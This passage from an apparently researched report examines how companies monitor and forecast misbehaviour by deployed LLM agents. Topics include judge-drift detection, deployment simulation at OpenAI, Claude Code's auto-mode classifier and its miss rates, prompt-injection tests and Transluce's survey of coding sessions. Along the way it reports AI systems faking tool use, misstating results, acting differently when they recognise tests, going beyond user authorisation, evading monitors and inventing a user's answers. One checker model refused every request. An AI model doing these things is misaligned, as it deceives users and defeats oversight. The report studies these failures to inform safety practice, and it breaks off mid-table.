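An alarm based on a judge's scores can also go off because the judge has changed. Companies often reach their judge through another company's API, and that company can update the model without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 language model APIs every hour for more than four months, using the probabilities the models gave to their next word or word fragment. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 of them. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they couldn't share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

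*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with "anchors", a fixed set of old replies that people have already graded. The current judge regrades one anchor after every few live replies. A change in the agent can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades shifts, the judge must have changed.

Li runs one group of betting accounts on the live scores and another on the anchors. If only the live accounts raise an alarm, Li concludes that the agent has become worse. If the anchor accounts raise one first, or within a set number of replies after the live alarm, Li concludes that the judge has changed. The waiting period matters because a stricter judge can lower the live scores enough to set off the live alarm before the anchor accounts raise theirs.

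The main set-up needs 200 human-graded anchors and no further human labels during monitoring. A cheap judge scores every reply. A stronger judge scores about 30% of them and regrades an anchor after every five replies. This costs about 64% as much as using the stronger judge on every reply.

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 replies from an assistant dataset, with any change made at reply 300. When the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method reported a judge change in all 60 runs, typically about 500 replies after the switch. Li's comparison with other methods implies that two of those alarms came before the switch. The method never attributed the switch to the agent, partly because the live accounts detect only falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them.

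A stricter grading prompt was a harder test. With a waiting period of 300 replies, the method reported a judge change in 110 of 120 runs. In half of those runs the agent had also become worse, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there too. A company that gets this verdict therefore still has to check the agent. On a second dataset, of summaries, the method was right in all 120 runs. (The paper's abstract says 240, but its detailed results list 120.)

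When only the agent had become worse, the method detected the decline in 41 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 56 of 60 on the second. It wrongly reported a change in the judge in two runs on each dataset.

Li also ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. The table shows the results for the assistant dataset.

| Method | False alarms without a change | Caught the lenient judge | Caught the strict judge |
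|---|---|---|---|
| Betting accounts | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Ordinary test repeated at the 5% level | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The Page–Hinkley test, which AI Stupid Level uses for its public tracker, kept false alarms low but missed nearly all of the lenient changes. It did better on the summaries, where it caught 40% of the lenient changes and all of the strict ones.

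With too few anchors, the method can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the agent. It did so for 48 of 60 artificial judge changes when it used 50 anchors and one regrade every 20 replies. The refund company might need far more than 200 anchors, because if its judge's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2%, the measured violation rate would nearly double, but the judge would flag only about two more of 200 acceptable anchors. Li's anchors also cover all topics together, so they are less likely to reveal a change in how the judge grades a single topic.

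### Alarms within a single conversation

A monitor can also check a conversation after each reply and stop it before more harm occurs. False alarms add up over a session, as they do with checks on tool calls. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) studies monitors that read a model's internal activity. In one of its tests, 173 agent runs had 2,237 points at which to check, or about 13 per run.

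*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method than betting. Another model scores the conversation's safety after every step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the company collects past conversations that were safe and notes the lowest score in each. Because only the lowest score is used, each conversation counts as one trial, however many steps it had.

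If n is the number of safe conversations and r is the share of them that a threshold would flag, the company picks the highest threshold for which

(n × r + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest false-alarm rate it will accept. With 99 safe conversations and a 5% limit, the threshold can flag at most four of them. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version keeps it there with a chosen probability.

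Schirmer and colleagues compared this with the e-process in *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025). An e-process is a type of betting account, and this one grows when a run's scores look more like those of past failures than those of past successes. If the company knew the exact probability of each sequence of scores, Ville's inequality would give the threshold. But the company has to estimate these probabilities from past runs, so the guarantee doesn't hold exactly. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore also set a threshold from past successful runs.

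| Test | False alarms | Problems caught | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step maths | Within the limit, except for the e-process with Ville's threshold, which exceeded 5% and 10% limits on one model | The stricter single threshold and the calibrated e-process caught about equally many | The single thresholds gave alarms about halfway through, earlier than the e-processes |
| Harmful replies (FineHarm) | Within the limit | The single thresholds caught the most, close to 100% | The single thresholds were earlier |
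| Conversations with people trying to provoke harm | Within the limit | The calibrated e-process caught the most, but under 80% | The single thresholds were earlier |

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice between these methods. On the maths problems, with a 30% false-alarm limit, scores from a model trained to grade reasoning caught over 90% of one model's wrong answers. The answering model's own word probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to use, caught about 50%.

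Sadhuka and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the e-process. On HotpotQA questions, with a 40% limit, it caught 78% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 31%. A single calibrated threshold caught only 36% of failures, but its false-alarm rate was lower, at 12%. The scores were probabilities that a model wrote out as text. They may have clustered on a few round numbers, making the threshold hard to set precisely.

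These limits apply to each conversation, so with a 5% limit the refund company could still interrupt about 2,500 acceptable sessions a month. It could limit the miss rate instead, but then it would have to accept whatever false-alarm rate resulted. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, the false-alarm rate was high when they required few misses.

### What the guarantees assume

Traffic can change while a stream is being monitored, but the human labels still have to come from the same traffic as the judge's scores. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026), which describes the GLIDE library, calls this the assumption "most often violated in practice", typically because the labels are older than the outputs they correct. Out-of-date labels can cause a false alarm or hide a real problem.

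One of GLIDE's monitors also relies on a normal approximation, for which Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 human labels per batch. Fifty is far too few for the refund agent. At a violation rate of 0.1%, about 95% of batches of 50 labels would contain no violations, and the margin of error calculated from the human labels alone would then be zero.

The thresholds for single conversations rely more heavily on past data, because the calibration conversations have to resemble future ones. Xie argues that this assumption is hard to justify for deployed language models, since users adapt to earlier replies, information sources change and developers update the models. Xie suggests that after an alarm, the company may need to suspend its old guarantees and rebuild them under the new conditions.

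A strict false-alarm limit also requires many calibration runs. With Sadhuka and colleagues' usual settings, the calibrated e-process needs at least 116 successful runs for a 5% limit. For a 0.1% limit it needs about 10,200, and with fewer it never raises an alarm.

None of the five papers that propose or test these monitors reports a trial on a live product. Li, for example, built the test streams from existing datasets, and Merad and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated data. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* tested live services repeatedly, but for changes in the models, not violations. The refund company should therefore try a monitor on its own old logs first. Replaying quiet months would show how often the monitor gives false alarms, and adding known violations would show how long it takes to detect them.

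## Can violation rates be predicted before release?

Developers can use old logs to estimate how a new version might behave before any customer uses it. OpenAI forecasts violation rates from past ChatGPT conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared these forecasts with the actual rates after release. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate, and the other five were too low.

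### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps.

1. OpenAI picks random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
4. OpenAI fixes a judge's instructions for each category of misbehaviour, has the judge grade the replies, and records the share it flags as the forecast.
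5. After release, the same judge grades real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

The refund company could do the same by cutting off each of last month's sessions at a random customer message and letting the new version answer.

The same judge identifies violations before and after release, so its mistakes affect both the forecast and the later measurement. The two can therefore agree and still be far from the true violation rate.

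Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, from hate speech to false claims about completed work. They left out business accounts, developers' traffic and conversations with attached files, so the results mainly describe ordinary ChatGPT use.

### Which way a rate will move

The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's difficult prompts on nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 cases the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in seven.

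Much of that gap comes from extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the difficult extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change at any of the three releases, which counted as three misses. Without extremism, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the difficult prompts score seven. If small changes count too, the scores are 17 and 16 out of 24. Still, the simulation did predict an increase, which is impossible with a set of prompts that every model passes.

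The simulation was wrong in only one of the 13 cases, but the error was large. It predicted that sexual-content violations would fall by a third with GPT-5.2, but they rose by two-thirds.

GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The audit in step 3 also found this behaviour when Williams and colleagues later simulated the release. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

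### How far off the rates were

Across all three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are always much more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

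| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
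| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only three.

Williams and colleagues had planned a formal comparison with the no-change assumption. They scored each forecast by how surprising the actual result would be if the forecast were right. If p is the forecast and q the actual share of replies, the score is

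−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)],

and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Its big win on tool results almost exactly offset its loss on untrue facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of what remained.

The simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But before release, a company can't know which categories will change that much, only which forecasts differ a lot from the current rate. Eight forecasts for GPT-5.4 did, and five of them got the direction right. The other three made the worst kind of mistake for a release decision, predicting that harassment, untrue facts and calculator hacking would become less common when all three became more common.

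The forecasts in the table also weren't ready on release day. Williams and colleagues registered a first set just before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April, before looking at the real results. The first set was not statistically significantly better than either the no-change assumption or the difficult prompts. The second set did beat the difficult prompts, but after the team corrected errors in the comparison, that advantage was only just significant (p = 0.047), and they don't count it as confirmed.

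### Where the errors come from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own users. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and A the actual rate. Then

A/F = (A/S) × (S/F).

The model and the kind of messages are the same in A and S, so A/S measures how much the simulation differs from the real product. S/F measures the effect of using older conversations. If an unrealistic simulation halves the rate and the older conversations double it, the two effects cancel out and the forecast is right by luck.

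The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had reproduced the real product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

The choice of conversations matters too. For the typical category, the violation rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but the variation is still a reason to replay the most recent conversations.

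A replay also tests only one reply, and the conversation before it took place with the old model. If a new refund agent gives in only after a customer has argued with it for several turns, the replay will show it arguments that customers made to the old model. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates in early experiments, but those experiments were on ordinary chat.

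### Replaying an agent's tools

Agent sessions are harder to replay because the tools act on a world that has changed since the original session. If the refund company replayed a session with live tools, the new version might pay a customer twice, but with the tools switched off, it couldn't look up the order.

OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. GPT-5.5 did the tasks and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

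A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared the real and simulated endings of each session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where guessing would give 50%.

That result depends on the judge. OpenAI reports that in later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated sessions passed as real about 42% of the time. Even sessions that look real can produce the wrong violation rate. A more direct check is to rerun the old model on its own tasks. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

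Forecasts for coding agents have been tested less than those for chat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted slightly more misbehaviour than with GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor, and put severe misbehaviour at 0.01% for both models. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a rise in severe actions compared with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use. This is encouraging, but some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the forecast easier than one based only on the old model's traffic.

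### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which would make any forecast of its violation rate too low. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A model should be less likely to recognise a test built from replayed conversations than one built from invented ones, because replayed conversations come from real users.

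Williams and colleagues showed conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests. Exam-style questions and similar cues seemed to make the conventional tests recognisable.

They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of runs in a set of 15 tests for scheming. Nearly all of the statements in that set came from one test, on sabotaging safety research. In the other 14 tests the rate was about 1.8%, still around 100 times the rate in real conversations.

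The results are less reassuring for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found signs in Astra's reasoning that it recognised a test in 9.6% of its simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The last figure is a rough baseline because a mix of models produced those sessions. On tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. But this comparison can't rule out awareness that Astra left out of its written reasoning.

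How much this could distort a forecast depends on when the model becomes suspicious. If suspicion stopped Astra from misbehaving but arose equally often in all tasks, it would hide about a tenth of violations. If it arose mainly in tasks where Astra could overstep, suspicion in roughly 5,200 tasks could hide many times the 34 severe flags that OpenAI counted.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much more awareness of being tested in scenarios it had designed itself. Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

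### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to share them in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the violation rates in the rewritten replies with those in ChatGPT.

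For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. In Williams and colleagues' own analysis, the factor was 2.44 for forecasts based on WildChat and 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts in that analysis also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Forecasts based on WildChat were much less accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work and lying about tools. Errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Since an error factor is never below 1, the six should average at least 37, but the reported average for all eight misalignment categories, which include those six, is 3.6. The two figures probably use different kinds of average, with a few very large errors producing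 the 37. Either way, most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they would be a poor basis for forecasting the refund agent's behaviour.

Outside testers usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error of misalignment forecasts from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most, with errors about three times as large, because the judge could no longer see what the model was unsure of.

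No other lab appears to have published a comparable check of forecasts against its own traffic. Sheahan and Carroll did use WildChat to compare 15 models from four labs, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. But both rankings might reflect general quality, and neither measures how often the other labs' models misbehave in real use.

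### The margin a release limit needs

If a forecast may be too low by a factor of k, a company with a tolerance of T should release only when the forecast is at most T/k. The table applies this to the refund agent's 0.1% limit and shows how often each margin would have been too small for GPT-5.4. It assumes the company has already converted its forecast from single replies to whole sessions.

| Margin (k) | Highest forecast that passes | GPT-5.4 categories where the margin was too small |
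|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 12 of 20 |
| 2 | 0.05% | 5 of 20 |
| 3 | 0.033% | 3 of 20 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 1 of 20 |
| 25 | 0.004% | 0 of 20 |

A margin of two would have failed a quarter of the time. A margin of five would have failed only for calculator hacking, but 20 categories are too few to show that it is reliable. Even if the categories were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

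A large margin also blocks some agents that meet the limit. An agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half its limit, would fail with a margin of three or five even if the forecast were perfect. A larger margin also requires more data. If the company finds no violations, it needs about 15,000 simulated sessions to show that the simulated rate is below 0.02%, compared with 3,000 for 0.1%.

The company may be able to use a smaller margin if it first simulates its current version. Suppose that version breaks the rule in 0.06% of real sessions but only 0.04% of simulated ones. The real rate is 1.5 times the simulated rate, so if the new version breaks the rule in 0.03% of simulated sessions, the company would forecast a real rate of 0.045%. This assumes that the simulation underestimates both versions' rates by the same proportion, which may not hold if the new version uses its tools differently.

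OpenAI now avoids part of the problem by comparing simulations of the old and new models. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the typical error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance. So a company would still need some margin, and it should check the forecast against the first few thousand live sessions.

### Behaviour too rare to forecast

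For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues put the lowest rate at which their audit could reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations. They assumed that the audit would always notice a behaviour that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing at least one, which leaves a 0.5% chance for each. A behaviour expected to appear 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, and 20 cases in a sample of 700,000 conversations is a rate of 0.0029%.

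That sample came from real use after release. The forecast used only about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, for which the same rule gives a floor of 0.01%. OpenAI's summary puts the lowest rate that the method can be expected to measure much lower, at 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain no cases 37% of the time.

Severe acts can matter even when they are very rare. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. In a service with 100 million conversations a month, it would happen about ten times in that month. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the uneven sample, similar to what YouTube does with videos.

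Even that would miss a danger that arises only with a new tool, because no past conversation includes the tool. To find such dangers, a company needs tests that deliberately give the model an opportunity to misbehave. Astra received no flags at the highest severity level in simulated coding tasks, but it attacked outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises. Those exercises can't show how often Astra would do this in ordinary work, but they revealed a behaviour that a replay of everyday coding could easily miss.

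## How often do deployed monitors miss violations or raise false alarms?

Forecasts can be wrong, so a company may also check a live agent's actions as they happen. Anthropic has published error rates for one such monitor, the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. In March 2026, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of dangerous ones. Its miss rate in other tests ranged from about 6% to 81%, largely because the tests used different actions and defined violations differently.

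### How auto mode decides

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that many had stopped reading them. In auto mode, fixed rules allow routine actions, such as reading files, and a language model classifier decides whether to allow riskier ones, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

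The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information and can overturn the flag.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real work | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
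| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch violations that the first stage missed. It cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage would prevent about 810 false alarms and let through about one more dangerous action. That is worthwhile unless a missed dangerous action does nearly 800 times as much harm as a false alarm, which it might if the action deletes a production database.

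A false alarm in auto mode causes fairly little disruption because the agent receives the reason its action failed and usually finds another way. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user. In a session of 200 harmless actions, the first stage alone would produce about 17 false alarms, close to the limit of 20. Both stages together would produce less than one on average.

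The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from so few actions. It corresponds to nine misses out of 52. For a share p of n items, the Wilson 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For nine out of 52, this gives about 9% to 30%. (The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.) The false-alarm rate is much more precise, at about 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 actions were harmless. If a few were dangerous, some of the 40 or so blocks were correct.

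The interval for misses also accounts only for chance, and how the actions were selected may matter more. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to choose what information the classifier sees, which tends to make the result better than it would be on new actions.

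In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

To convert a monitor's miss rate into a violation rate, a company needs to know how often the agent attempts something dangerous. If an agent does so once in 10,000 actions and the monitor misses 17% of those attempts, about one action in 59,000 is an uncaught violation. A session of 200 actions then has a 0.34% chance of containing at least one uncaught violation, which is more than three times the refund agent's tolerance.

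### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

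| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so this kind of human review adds little protection.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because mistakes in the test environment couldn't hurt their own projects. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. These effects could partly cancel out, but the study can't show by how much.

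About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic attributes this to longer sessions. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The experiment has two larger gaps. First, Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for either side, even though a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. Second, it doesn't say how many different commands it planted. If there were only a few, replacing one could change auto mode's 89% considerably, even with many testers. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas the 52 real actions in the March test often looked like reasonable ways to help. That difference, as well as improvements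 to the classifier, could explain why the miss rate fell from 17% to 11%.

Anthropic had an interest in a favourable result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and promoted the feature there by reporting that adopters on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest design flaws to explain. The result is good evidence that auto mode beats people who click through routine requests, but not that it beats an engineer carefully checking a change to a system they know well. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

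Anthropic made a similar point in March, when it wrote that whether 17% is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". For users who skip all permission checks, auto mode reduces the share of dangerous actions that go through from 100% to 17%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with checks off, so this group is large. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

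This is a sound argument for choosing auto mode over no checks, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company still needs a limit based on the harm it can bear. It should also count total violations, because auto mode lets agents work for longer without interruption. The testers let through 86% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many under auto mode for the same number to get through.

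### Weaker evidence from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose which mode to use. If they followed Anthropic's advice and kept manual review for risky infrastructure, the manual sessions would have contained more opportunities for serious harm, regardless of which mode was safer.

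One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reported that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work", but false alarms alone could produce that figure. If each session had 26 harmless actions and auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of such actions, about 10% of sessions would include at least one block.

Apollo Research, an outside tester, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifier. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the test attacks, so the improvement probably isn't just a fix for known examples. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

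Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hostile instructions. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode, so the test can't show how much the monitor contributed. The monitor's effect is clearer in OpenAI's Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

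### Requests that leave the limits unclear

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The classifier judged 160 of the 253 actions, and on those its miss rate was 70.3% and its false-alarm rate was 31.9%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the kind of work tested, and don't regard the two results as contradictory.

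A later study shows how much such a rate depends on who decides what the user authorised. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 requests through Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's reference answer allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention that limit. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the permission checker approves the deletion.

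The three checkers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of authorised ones, respectively. There was no statistically significant evidence that any of them could tell the two apart. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output, so no checker had access to those rules, though a cautious one might have requested clarification.

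Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had each checker judge the same actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas changing the threshold usually reduces one but increases the other. The agents also behaved better, and none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the rules stated. Yang and colleagues took the rules from the reference answers, so the rules were always complete and correct, but rules written by busy users won't always be. The refund company has an advantage here because its policy service supplies the authorised amount for each order.

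Results also varied when Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests, missing 13, 10 and 16 of them. Even within a single run, the miss rate is uncertain. The run with 13 misses had a rate of 54%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 72%.

A stronger model didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its checker, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

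### OpenAI's alert counts

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, the monitor checked tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming.

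These counts can't show how many violations the monitor missed, because the number of alerts, like the number of flags from a judge, depends on how many violations there were and on the monitor's miss and false-alarm rates. The published counts don't determine any of the three.

Suppose a monitor raised 1,000 alerts across 20 million trajectories. It might have caught all of 1,000 violations, or only a tenth of 10,000. There might also have been no violations and a false-alarm rate of 0.005%. Human reviewers can rule out the last possibility by reading the alerts, but they can't use the alerts to distinguish between the first two.

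Violations found without the monitor are more informative. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. If there were 30 such reports, for example, we could be 95% confident that the monitor misses less than about 10% of incidents of that kind. But employees can't report misbehaviour they don't notice, and an agent that hid its misbehaviour well enough to fool them might fool the monitor too.

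Reading random trajectories that raised no alert would avoid this bias but take a lot of work. If the monitor had missed 1,000 violations among 20 million trajectories, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 trajectories for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Planting known violations, as in Anthropic's experiment, takes less work. OpenAI's tests of the monitor could also measure the miss rate if OpenAI recorded how many attempts produced no alert. To measure a miss rate of around 10% to within three percentage points, the refund company would need about 385 planted sessions. It should base them on real violations where it can, since the monitor may detect invented ones more easily.

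### Severe violations in 8,600 coding sessions

A monitor can also search old sessions for violations that people and live checks missed. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce used one to search about 8,600 coding sessions, some from its own staff and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions from open-source developers. Transluce looked for two behaviours. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a review or monitoring process without the user's permission, for instance by merging code that still needs approval. "Overselling" means telling the user that work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports.

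In one case of overselling, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature. The question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices, wrote them into a file of agreed decisions and presented a summary. The user asked where the answers had come from.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat, severe | SWE-chat, all cases | Transluce, severe | Transluce, all cases |
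|---|---|---|---|---|
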